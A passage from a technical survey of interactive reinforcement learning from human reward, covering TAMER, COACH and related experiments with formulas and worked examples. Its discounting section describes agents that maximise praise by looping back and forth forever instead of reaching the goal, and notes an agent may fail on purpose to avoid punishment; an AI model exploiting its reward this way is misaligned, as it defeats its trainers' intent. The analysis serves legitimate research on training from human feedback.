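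Later Tetris agents did much better while keeping a linear model. In the misbehaviour experiment, the model had 46 features, and after about 720 placements the results fell into two clusters. Of 79 agents, 47 cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared one line or fewer. All 79 used the same model and learning rule, so a limit on what the model could represent does not explain the 23 failures. The trainers may have differed in skill, and the deliberate misbehaviour may have caused some of the failures.

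*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) also used 46 features. It added the total depth of the wells and the depth of the deepest well to the 21 features from 2008, then added the square of each of these 23 numbers. The model was still a weighted sum, but the squares let it treat the same change differently on different boards. Raising a column from 4 rows to 5 increases its squared height by 9, while raising it from 14 to 15 adds 29. With suitable weights, the model can therefore penalise extra height more heavily when the stack is already near the top.

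In their control group, 16 people trained an agent over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. The agents went on to clear an average of 926.5 lines per game, about fourteen times the 2008 figure. Another 16 people saw a chart of the lines cleared in each game. They trained for significantly longer, and their agents averaged 1,241.8 lines, but the difference in lines cleared was not statistically significant.

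Li and colleagues still trained a linear model by making a small correction after each signal, so neither the linear model nor this training method limits an agent to 66 lines. The improvement could have come from the new features, the longer training, or both. Their agents still cleared far fewer lines than the hundreds of thousands that the cross-entropy method had reached with fewer features.

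A cleaner test would replace the person with a program whose reward function the researcher knows. The program would use weights w* that produce very good play, such as those found by the cross-entropy method. In one version, it would reward each placement with w* · Δf, which TAMER's model can match exactly. If the agent still stopped improving at a low level after thousands of games, the cause would be the way it was trained. The researcher could then test whether a shrinking step size, or a single fit to all the recorded signals, solved the problem.

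In another version, the program would give +1 for the placement that w* ranks highest and −1 for every other. The best placement would be the same as before, but a weighted sum of the changes almost certainly could not match the rewards. The researcher would collect a large and varied set of placements and directly compute the weights with the smallest squared error, so the step size would not affect the result. If an agent using those weights played badly, the linear function would be too weak to model this kind of reward, even though it can express the policy that generated the rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed a similar control in 2012, in which a fixed function would relabel the placements that people had judged, but they wanted to find out whether misbehaviour had made the trainers' feedback worse.

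Fitting weights directly to the human trainers' recorded signals would also show whether the live training was at fault. If the agents played no better with these weights than with the ones they had learned live, and did well with both versions of the program, the problem would lie in the human feedback. There may have been too little of it, or the trainers may not have known Tetris well enough to teach it.

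## TAMER in Mountain Car: delayed feedback and nonlinear features

In Tetris, a trainer has time to judge each placement before the next one. Many tasks move faster, so Knox and Stone also tested TAMER in Mountain Car, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car starts at a random point near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. It cannot drive straight up, so it has to swing back and forth between the two slopes until it has enough momentum. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The state is the car's position and velocity.

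The environmental reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. An agent that learns only from this reward therefore gets no early sign that driving away from the goal can help. A trainer who knows this can reward the agent immediately for doing so, so the task suits a myopic agent with a well-informed trainer.

The car acts too quickly for the trainer to keep up. Each step lasted about 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven actions per second (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework*). By the time a trainer has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the car has taken several more. A simulation can run more slowly, but this may change the character of the task, and it isn't an option with a real helicopter.

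### Dividing a signal among recent actions

Knox and Stone assumed that each key press is meant for a single action, and described the trainer's delay with a probability density p(τ), where τ is the time between the action and the press. Counting back from the press, let step i begin tᵢ seconds earlier and end tᵢ₋₁ seconds earlier, with t₀ = 0. The credit for that step is the probability that the trainer meant it:

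cᵢ = ∫ p(τ) dτ, from τ = tᵢ₋₁ to τ = tᵢ

A step's credit is the area under the density between the start and end of the step. The total area is 1, so the credits add up to 1.

The Mountain Car experiment used a uniform density, which treats all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so the density is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. The latest step began only 0.15 seconds before the press, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The step before it ran from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds before the press. Only the part between 0.3 and 0.2 seconds counts, so its credit is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The table also includes an alternative, a gamma density with a long tail.

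| Step, latest first | Seconds before the press | Credit, Uniform(0.2, 0.6) | Credit, Gamma(2.0, 0.28) delayed by 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| All earlier steps | more than 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 |

These numbers apply when the press comes at the end of a step. If it came 0.05 seconds into a step, the five latest steps would get 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The published pseudocode seems not to account for this difference, since it reads the clock and collects key presses only once per step. A press made early in a step would count as if it had come at the end, so credit would go to actions up to 0.15 seconds too recent.

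Knox and colleagues had proposed the gamma density, whose formula is

p(τ) = τ e^(−τ/0.28) / 0.28²

It rises to a peak at 0.28 seconds and then falls slowly. They chose it to roughly match the reaction times that the psychologist William Hockley published in 1984. His subjects searched a display and pressed a button to report what they found, which is similar to watching an agent and judging it. As written, the formula gives some credit to actions that have only just happened, so it needs a gap at the start. Knox and colleagues used a gap of 0.3 seconds, while Knox and Stone used at least 0.2 seconds in all their agents. The table moves the whole curve 0.2 seconds later, which is one way to add the gap.

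With this gamma density, more than half of the credit goes to actions that the uniform density ignores. That would help a trainer who often takes a second to respond, but it would spread a quick trainer's praise over many actions she did not mean to praise. Knox and colleagues suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time on a visual search task before training and adjusting the density accordingly. In Mountain Car, they used the same uniform density for every trainer.

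Two assumptions behind the credit rule are doubtful. The first is that the trainer is judging a single action, when they may be judging a whole stretch of driving. Knox and Stone accepted this but expected it to do little harm, because the rule spreads the credit over neighbouring steps anyway. The second is that, apart from the delay, every moment is equally likely to prompt a press. A trainer watching for the car to turn back is probably more likely to respond to the turn than to the steps just before it.

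No rule of this kind can handle feedback about the future. Knox and colleagues give the example of a dog staring at a cupcake. Its owner shouts "No!" because she objects to what the dog is about to do, not to the staring. A rule that applies feedback only to past behavior would punish the dog for staring. Sophie's trainers had often given praise for future actions, and Knox and Stone's published Mountain Car instructions warned trainers against it.

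After computing the credits, the agent uses them to combine the features of the recent steps into a single list:

F = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the list of features for step i. The agent then applies the usual gradient rule to the combined list:

w ← w + α(h − w · F)F

Because the model is linear, w · F is also the credit-weighted average of the model's predictions for the individual steps. The rule therefore moves this average towards the trainer's signal. A neural network's prediction for a weighted average of inputs generally differs from the weighted average of its predictions for each input. Deep TAMER instead weights each action's loss separately.

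Suppose there are only two features, one equal to 1 when the car accelerates left and the other equal to 1 when it accelerates right. The car has just switched from right to left, so the three latest steps are "left" and the one before them is "right". The trainer presses "good" because she likes the switch. With the uniform density, "left" gets a credit of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 and "right" gets 0.375. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, they become 0.0625 and 0.0375. The agent now prefers "left", but the weight for "right", the action the trainer wanted it to stop, has also increased.

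Other presses can correct this. Suppose the trainer later presses "bad" after the car has accelerated right for a full second. Then F is (0, 1), the error is −1.0375, and the weight for "right" drops to about −0.066, while the weight for "left" stays the same. The agent can tell the two actions apart because the mix of recent actions differs from press to press. If every press came just after a switch, with the same mix, the agent could never learn from the feedback which action the trainer had meant.

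### Bumps over position and velocity

Accelerating in whatever direction the car is already moving adds energy to each swing and would usually get it up the hill eventually. A linear model of the two state variables, position and velocity, can express this rule if it has separate weights for each action. It needs only velocity, with a positive weight for "accelerate right" and a negative one for "accelerate left".

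Reaching the goal quickly is harder because it depends on exactly when the car turns back, which the instructions told trainers to pay attention to. If a linear model uses only the raw position and velocity, the boundary between the states where it prefers left and those where it prefers right is always a straight line on a graph of velocity against position. If the trainer's preferred turning points form a curve, the model cannot match them.

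Knox and Stone got around this with features called Gaussian radial basis functions, or RBFs. Imagine a tabletop with position along one edge and velocity along the other, so that every state of the car is a point on it. A grid of smooth, round bumps covers the table. Each bump is a feature, and its value is the height of the bump at the car's current point:

fⱼ(x, v) = exp(−[(x − xⱼ)² + (v − vⱼ)²] / 2σ²)

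Here x and v are the position and velocity, rescaled to similar ranges. The bump is centred at (xⱼ, vⱼ), and σ sets its width. Its value is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes three such grids for its Sarsa agent, one for each action. In the weighted sum, a positive weight makes a hill and a negative weight makes a hollow, so a linear model can represent a curved surface.

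For the toy car that should stay in the middle of its lane, the reward model can use three bumps of width 0.5, one at the left edge, one in the middle and one at the right edge. Weights of −1.18, 1.32 and −1.18 then match the trainer's rewards of −1, 1 and −1, to within rounding. The feature x² also worked, but only because the rewards happened to fit a parabola with its peak in the middle. The three bumps could match any rewards at those positions, so the designer doesn't have to guess the shape of the curve.

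Bumps also control how far the effect of a key press spreads. With raw position and velocity as features, a press can change predictions even for states far from those the trainer was judging. A bump responds mainly to states near its centre. If neighbouring centres are one width apart, a bump has a value of 0.61 at the next centre, 0.14 at the one after that and 0.01 at the third. Praise in one state therefore raises the prediction for similar states and barely affects distant ones. Very narrow bumps would make the model generalise as little as Sophie's table did, while with very wide ones each press would again affect predictions for most states.

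A human trainer gives few signals, so Knox and Stone expected models that generalise broadly to work best with TAMER. They also found that putting all features on a similar scale helped, probably because the agent learns in small steps and has few examples. Gaussian bumps are already on a similar scale, since their values all lie between 0 and 1.

The drawback, as with powers and products, is the number of features. A grid with k bumps along each of d dimensions has kᵈ bumps. With ten per dimension, Mountain Car needs 100 bumps, or 300 weights if each action has its own grid. A task with four numbers in its state would need 10,000 bumps per action, and one with ten numbers would need 10 billion. A grey image has one number per pixel, so even a 10 by 10 image with only two bumps per dimension would need 2¹⁰⁰ bumps, or about 10³⁰.

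This rules out a full grid for images, but not every linear model. A designer could place bumps only near the images that occur, or first reduce the image to a few useful numbers. Knox and Stone did something similar in Tetris when they added the squares of 23 board measurements as features. This added only 23 features, whereas a grid with two bumps per measurement would have needed more than eight million. Visitors trained the larger model at a robotics exhibition in 2009. Knox and Stone estimated from anecdotal evidence that it let a good trainer's agent clear five to ten times as many lines as before.

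### Nineteen trainers against two tuned learners

Nineteen people, four of them without a computer science background, trained Mountain Car agents. In their published instructions, which went to the AI students and postdocs in the group, Knox and Stone told trainers to drive the car themselves first until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. The trainers then trained an agent with single presses of the same two keys as in Tetris. Knox and Stone advised them to be consistent and prompt, and said that more frequent feedback generally helped, up to a point. At the end, the trainers sped up the simulation and watched 50 more episodes (attempts to reach the goal), punishing the agent if it got stuck.

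Each person trained three agents from scratch, for up to 20 episodes each. Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice and combined the results of the second and third.

The comparison agent, Sarsa(λ), learned from the environmental reward. The parameter λ sets how strongly it passes credit back to earlier actions. Like the TAMER agents, it used a linear model over Gaussian RBFs with gradient descent updates, an approach that was already known to work well in Mountain Car. A difference in learning speed would therefore be hard to attribute to one agent having a more powerful model.

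Knox and Stone tuned two versions of Sarsa, Sarsa-3 to earn the most total reward over the first 3 episodes and Sarsa-20 to earn the most over the first 20. For each version, they tried many values of one parameter at a time, kept the best, and repeated this for fifty or more iterations.

On average, the TAMER agents did better than Sarsa-3 throughout the 20 episodes. They also did better than Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, and about as well after that. Their cumulative reward stayed higher than that of either Sarsa agent for the whole run. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the TAMER agents took fewer steps in total to complete the same number of episodes. Knox and Stone acknowledged that the advantage was less dramatic than in Tetris.

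The results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups by results over all three runs, including the runs they then compared, so part of the gap is probably due to luck rather than skill. Technical background did not explain the differences between trainers, since the four without one did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

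How much training human reward saved depends on what counts as a learning trial. Tuning gave the Sarsa agents a strong start, but the comparison omits the episodes it used, which would also have to be run on a real machine. However, the comparison also omits the time the trainers spent preparing by driving the car and training a practice agent.

### Whether the bumps limited the agents

Later experiments suggest that the features could support better driving than the trainers had taught. Knox and Stone stopped training two of the 19 learned reward models, a typical one and the best one, then ran Sarsa for 500 episodes with and without their help. The most effective method added the predicted human reward to Sarsa's own estimates when Sarsa chose an action, but not when it learned from the result. The weight on the predicted reward shrank by 2 per cent after each episode, so about 13 per cent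 of it remained after 100 episodes.

An agent that followed the best reward model without further learning collected more total reward over the 500 episodes than Sarsa alone, which kept learning throughout. But Sarsa with help from either model eventually performed better than an agent that only followed that model. Sarsa also used a linear function of RBFs, so such functions could represent better policies than even the best trainer had produced.

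This result shows that bumps over position and velocity were adequate for driving the car well, so the shortfall more likely came from the trainers' knowledge, the limited feedback, or the way the agent learned from it. It does not prove that a linear model could have matched the trainers' rewards perfectly, because Sarsa predicts future environmental reward, which is a different function, and Knox and Stone had tuned the number and width of its bumps.

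Some evidence suggests that the learning method was part of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retrained the same two models from the recorded sessions, still using a linear function of RBFs, but changed how the agent assigned credit. Each step now produced one training example, whose label combined all the key presses that gave the step credit. The new models drove slightly better than the old ones. The feedback and the type of model were the same, so the improvement must have come from the training procedure. However, Knox and Stone also made other small changes and attributed the difference to implementation details, so it is unclear how much the new credit rule contributed.

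In another version, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) replaced the linear reward model with k-nearest neighbours, which stores past examples and predicts from the k most similar ones. They set k to the square root of the number of examples, so with 100 examples the model used the nearest 10. It can fit a curved surface without a designer choosing a grid of bumps. Two of the researchers trained the agents for ten episodes each, and the best way of combining their feedback with Sarsa beat Sarsa alone whether training started at once or after 20 or 60 episodes. But the researchers did not test a linear model under the same conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether the more flexible model helped.

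The 2010 experiments also gave a hint about what the reward models had learned. In one of the less successful combinations, Knox and Stone used the highest predicted reward in each state to measure how good that state was, and gave Sarsa extra reward for moving to better states. This influenced Sarsa less than any of the other seven methods they tried. They suggested that the trainers' feedback mostly indicated which action was better in a given state, and carried little information about which states were better. They also acknowledged that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states alone.

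## Discounting experiments and COACH: what a trainer's reward means

TAMER relies on the trainer's reward to account for an action's long-term effects. It also relies on her to give about the same reward whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state, because otherwise the model has no stable function to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) examined what happens when the agent looks further ahead. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether trainers still judge an action the same way after the agent's behaviour has changed.

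### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

An agent can treat a reward model's predictions as the reward function of an MDP and plan for the highest return at any discount factor γ, so it doesn't have to be myopic. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that systems trained by people had mostly used lower values, such as 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. The controller of a prosthetic arm had used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13 per cent of its value.

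They suspected that the reason was that trainers gave more praise than punishment, as Sophie's trainers had. In the records of 46 earlier trainers, 27 for Tetris and 19 for Mountain Car, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more praise than punishment.

Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk along a corridor to a goal, where the task ends. She gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. When the robot is one step away, finishing earns it 1 and then nothing more. It could instead step back, step forward again, and repeat this forever. The return from looping is

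(−0.5 + γ) + γ²(−0.5 + γ) + … = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.4/0.19, or about 2.1, so an agent that maximises its return never finishes. At γ = 0 the agent only compares +1 with −0.5, so it finishes. It stops finishing once γ rises above about 0.82. To make it finish, the trainer would have to raise the reward for the last step above about 2.1 at γ = 0.9, or about 25 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no finite reward is enough, because every lap adds another 0.5.

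Knox and Stone called such loops "positive circuits". The trainer in the corridor gives ordinary feedback that ranks the two actions correctly in every position. Even if a reward model reproduced her signals exactly, the robot would still walk back and forth.

### Training at different discount factors

To see whether real trainers' rewards contain such loops, Knox and Stone took 19 linear reward models from their earlier Mountain Car experiment. They fixed the weights and had new agents learn from each model at a range of discount factors, for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each. At γ = 1, the agents ended up never reaching the goal with any of the 19 models, and at γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each agent kept repeating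 roughly the same circuit.

Each reward model kept the same features and weights as γ rose, so limits on what the model could represent cannot explain why performance collapsed. But the trainers had taught myopic agents, and might have rewarded a more farsighted agent differently.

Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment in which each agent used its own discount factor during training. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 42 training sessions. A simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

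The agent, which they later named VI-TAMER, combined a TAMER reward model with a planning method called value iteration. The planner stores a value V(s) for each cell and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

The maximum is over the possible actions, and s′ is the cell that the action leads to. The planner went through the whole grid about 40 times between steps, so the robot almost always followed the best plan for its current reward model. The reward model was linear, with a Gaussian bump centred on every cell, which made it nearly as flexible as a table.

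Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. Knox and Stone showed the success rates in a bar chart, and their significance tests are consistent with these counts: all ten agents reached the water five times at γ = 0, seven of eight did at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The groups were small, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Trainers adapted to their agents. At γ = 0 they all gave mostly praise, whereas at 0.99 and 1 the majority gave mostly punishment. One trainer at 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left a positive loop. Because trainers adapt, human reward depends partly on the agent that receives it, so a reward model trained with one agent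 may not suit another.

### Removing the end of the task

A trainer could prevent loops by giving only negative reward, so that every extra step lowers the agent's total. But if the task can also end in failure, an agent may fail on purpose to avoid further negative reward. In 2013, Knox and Stone tried another remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. When the robot reached the water, it went straight back to the start and kept collecting reward, so the task never ended from the agent's point of view.

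With this change, a robot in the corridor that always walks forward earns +1 at every step. At γ = 0.9 its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.1 for looping, so finishing is now the better choice. Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the policies keep the same order. A trainer's general tendency to praise therefore does no harm, provided the agent plans well.

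Knox and Stone analysed the sessions of 107 new trainers. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 agents reached the water five times. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 did, and at γ = 1, where endless rewards add up without limit, 12 of 23 did. Success rates did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1.

The farsighted agents also coped better when their starting point or route changed. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with only one agent trained at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none at lower values. Unlike a myopic agent, which learns which step the trainer likes in each place, a farsighted agent can learn that she likes the destination. However, the agents may have visited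 different cells during training, which could explain part of the difference in the first test.

Planning over every cell is practical in a grid of 30 cells but not in most real tasks. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) therefore also tested a planner that, like many standard algorithms, mostly updated places near the robot. At γ = 0.99 in the endless task, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspected that praise was again the cause, because it raised the values of cells near the robot while unvisited cells kept their starting value of zero, so the robot tended to stay where it had already been.

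In a version with a pit that ended the task, the robots with this weaker planner succeeded significantly more often than those with the full planner. Knox and Stone thought the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and left farsighted learning in complex tasks as a research problem.

Even a myopic agent learns from signals that the trainer gives at different times, so it matters whether her standard stays the same.

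### Whether trainers judge the action or the improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog, again on Mechanical Turk. Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (strong praise).

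The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and participants had been told which to expect. In the third round it was alright for everyone, so its first step in that round was the same action in the same state for all participants, and only its earlier behaviour differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
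|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The feedback of the "bad" group differed significantly from that of each of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback depends on the agent's policy, and proposed a model of it called the advantage:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

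π is the agent's current policy. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from s onward. The advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much better action a is than what the agent usually does in s.

Suppose three actions in some state lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's later behaviour doesn't change. Feedback that equals the advantage then depends on the agent's habit:

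| Agent's usual action | Feedback on the worst action | On the middle action | On the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Best | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer who gives feedback like this praises the middle action while the agent performs poorly and punishes that action once the agent performs better. Her praise for the best action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so she can stop training without switching the agent into a separate mode.

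The dog experiment fits this model only in part. A dog whose behaviour stayed alright should have received 0, since it was doing what it usually did, but participants gave it clearly negative feedback. They may have been partly comparing its path with the fast route they wanted, or losing patience because it hadn't improved. The results show that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

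### COACH: changing the policy directly

If feedback is an advantage, the agent can use it without a reward model. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), is a variant of actor-critic learning, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback.

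The policy π(s,a) gives the probability of each action and depends on adjustable parameters θ. After feedback f on an action, the agent applies the update

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which the parameters raise the action's probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the fact that the agent takes some actions, and so receives feedback on them, more often than others.

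Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a score of 0. Softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives each action a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, feedback of +1 raises the score of the action just taken to 0.05 and lowers the other to −0.05, so the probability of the action just taken rises to about 0.525. Any positive feedback, however weak, makes that action more likely.

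The convergence argument is based on the average update. Each action occurs with probability π(s,a), which cancels the division by π(s,a) in the update, so with advantage feedback the average is α times the sum of A^π(s,a)∇π(s,a) over the actions. The V^π(s) terms add up to 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The remaining sum of Q^π(s,a)∇π(s,a) is a known formula for the direction that improves the expected return, and following it leads to a local optimum.

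In fast tasks, the trainer's feedback arrives late. COACH therefore applies each signal to a fading record of recent updates, called an eligibility trace, starting from a few steps back to allow for reaction time. The trainer can choose a trace that fades quickly to judge the latest actions, or one that fades slowly to reward a whole sequence.

### A robot with a camera

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera image to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller that could send feedback of −1, +1 or +4. With −1 or +1, the credit for earlier movements faded by about four-fifths within a second, but with +4 it barely faded in that time.

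The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in under two minutes. It learned to follow the ball, to hide from it, and to approach it from afar but back away when close. It also learned to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. For the fifth behaviour, going to the cylinder, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and sent +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

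The policy scored each action with a linear function of image features, plus an adjustable constant for each action. The researchers designed the features by hand. They extracted one map of the image for the ball's colour and one for the cylinder's, and summed each over an 8 by 8 grid. They passed the sums through three thresholds that roughly indicated distance, then combined neighbouring cells. With features that already picked out the right objects, a weighted sum was enough to control a robot from a camera.

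The researchers gave TAMER's reward model the same form and features. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons when the trainer taught it something new. Since COACH succeeded with the same features, TAMER's failures are weak evidence about what a linear function can represent. The comparison also put TAMER at a disadvantage, because the trainer used strategies that suited COACH and TAMER had no equivalent of the slowly fading trace.

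In another test, praise made a TAMER agent abandon the behaviour it was praised for. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it moved forward.

For example, suppose the model predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer presses once. A press is worth 1, so the error is 1 − 4 = −3. An update that corrects half of this error lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the prediction for moving forward. The trainer meant "that was good", but the update treated her press as a measurement that was lower than the prediction. A deep network trained to match the same number would also lower its prediction. Under COACH, the press would have made the agent more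 likely to stay.

### Reward, policy and advantage feedback compared

COACH has its own assumptions about the trainer. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three kinds of feedback a person might give. They also tested TAMER with each kind, using simulated feedback in a 10 by 10 grid and averaging over ten runs of 150 episodes.

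| Feedback | Number for action a in state s | Depends on the agent's policy? | TAMER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The task's reward for that step alone | No | Poor |
| Policy | 1 if it is the action the trainer wants, otherwise 0 | No | Good |
| Advantage | A^π(s,a) | Yes | Had difficulty |

TAMER's poor result with reward feedback shows that a stable target is not enough. A linear model could fit one-step rewards perfectly and the agent would still choose badly, because it would ignore later rewards. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 at once. A myopic agent always goes right, although left is better whenever γ is above 0.6. They point out that people don't typically give this kind of feedback, citing behavioural research by Ho and colleagues (2019).

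In the same example, COACH can go the wrong way with reward feedback because its update does not include the discount factor. It behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left even when the task's γ is 0.5 and right is better. Shah and colleagues therefore proposed E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and does not let the eligibility trace fade. Each reward signal then credits all the actions that led up to it. With advantage feedback, the long trace does no harm on average, because the expected advantage of the agent's later actions is zero.

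They proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy isn't optimal. For policy feedback, the proof assumes that the signals continue indefinitely. In a corridor that ends at the goal, the signals stop when the agent finishes. If the trainer gives 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, then at γ = 0.9 an agent one step from the goal gets a return of 1 for finishing and 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7, for stepping back and forth forever. Positive circuits can therefore arise even when the trainer only marks actions as right or wrong.

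*Policy Shaping* (Griffith and colleagues, 2013) also used right-or-wrong judgements. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, the method treats each judgement as evidence about which policy the trainer wants, instead of as an amount to predict or maximise. Suppose a trainer presses the correct key 80 per cent of the time, and an action is initially as likely to be right as wrong. After three "good" presses and one "bad" press, the probability that it is right is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent. Another "good" press can only raise that probability, so weak praise would not have caused the robot to move.

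This reading also doesn't need loops or long-term sums, because the agent isn't collecting reward. But the trainer still has to judge by a fixed standard. If she praises a detour because it is an improvement, the agent counts that as evidence that she wants the detour. When she later punishes it, the new signals first have to cancel the old ones.

### Whether TAMER can follow a moving target

The best argument for TAMER is that its updates favour recent signals, so it can follow a trainer whose standards change. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could work with advantage feedback if the model adapted quickly enough, and note that MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER did well with such feedback in other experiments.

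A sound argument supports this defence. In each state, V^π(s) is the same for all actions, so the advantage ranks them by their expected return under the current policy. An agent that always had the correct advantages could switch to the best action in each state, wait for the new advantages, and switch again. This is a form of policy iteration, which always reaches an optimal policy in a finite MDP.

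The trainer judges only the actions the agent takes, so the model's predictions for other actions can become outdated. In the example with returns of 0, 5 and 10, suppose an agent that usually takes the worst action tries both of the others and learns their advantages, 5 and 10. It switches to the best action, and the trainer gradually praises that action less. The model correctly lowers its prediction for the best action, but its prediction for the middle action stays at 5 because the agent no longer takes it. Once the prediction for the best action falls below 5, the agent goes back to the middle action and has to be punished before it returns to the best one. If the trainer stops giving feedback instead of giving weaker praise, the original TAMER skips the update and avoids this relapse. Knox and Stone's grid-world version updated its model at every step, even without feedback, so it lacked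 this protection.

A larger step size would not solve the problem, because it would also make the prediction for the best action fall faster. In the robot test, the model's adjustment to the latest signal caused the mistake. Giving old signals less weight also leaves the model with fewer signals to learn from.

If the trainer's reward changes with the agent's policy, no fixed function of state and action can match it, whether the function is linear or a deep network. In the dog experiment, the same step received an average of 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog and −18.3 from people who had seen an alright one. A model that receives only the state and the action must predict the same number for both groups. Even the midpoint, −4.25, misses each average by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and more data or more layers would not reduce that error. The model would need the agent's recent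 behaviour as an additional input, and enough feedback at different stages of training to learn how that behaviour affects the reward.

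## Deep TAMER in Atari Bowling: a deep and a linear reward model compared

In all the experiments so far, people chose the linear model's inputs by hand: the number of holes in a Tetris board, a grid of bumps over position and velocity, or a map of the pink ball's position in the camera image. Warnell and colleagues wanted a TAMER agent to learn from a video game's screen without hand-designed features. They built a deep version, Deep TAMER, and compared it with the original linear one on the Atari game Bowling.

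In Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down at one end of the lane, releases the ball, and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. The four actions are do nothing, up, down and bowl. Scoring follows ten-pin bowling, but without extra balls after the tenth round, so the maximum score is 270.

### From pixels to a predicted reward

The agent acts about 20 times per second. Its state is the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, which makes 51,200 numbers. A network learning from all of these would need far more feedback than a person can give in 15 minutes, so Warnell and colleagues split the reward model into an encoder and a small reward head.

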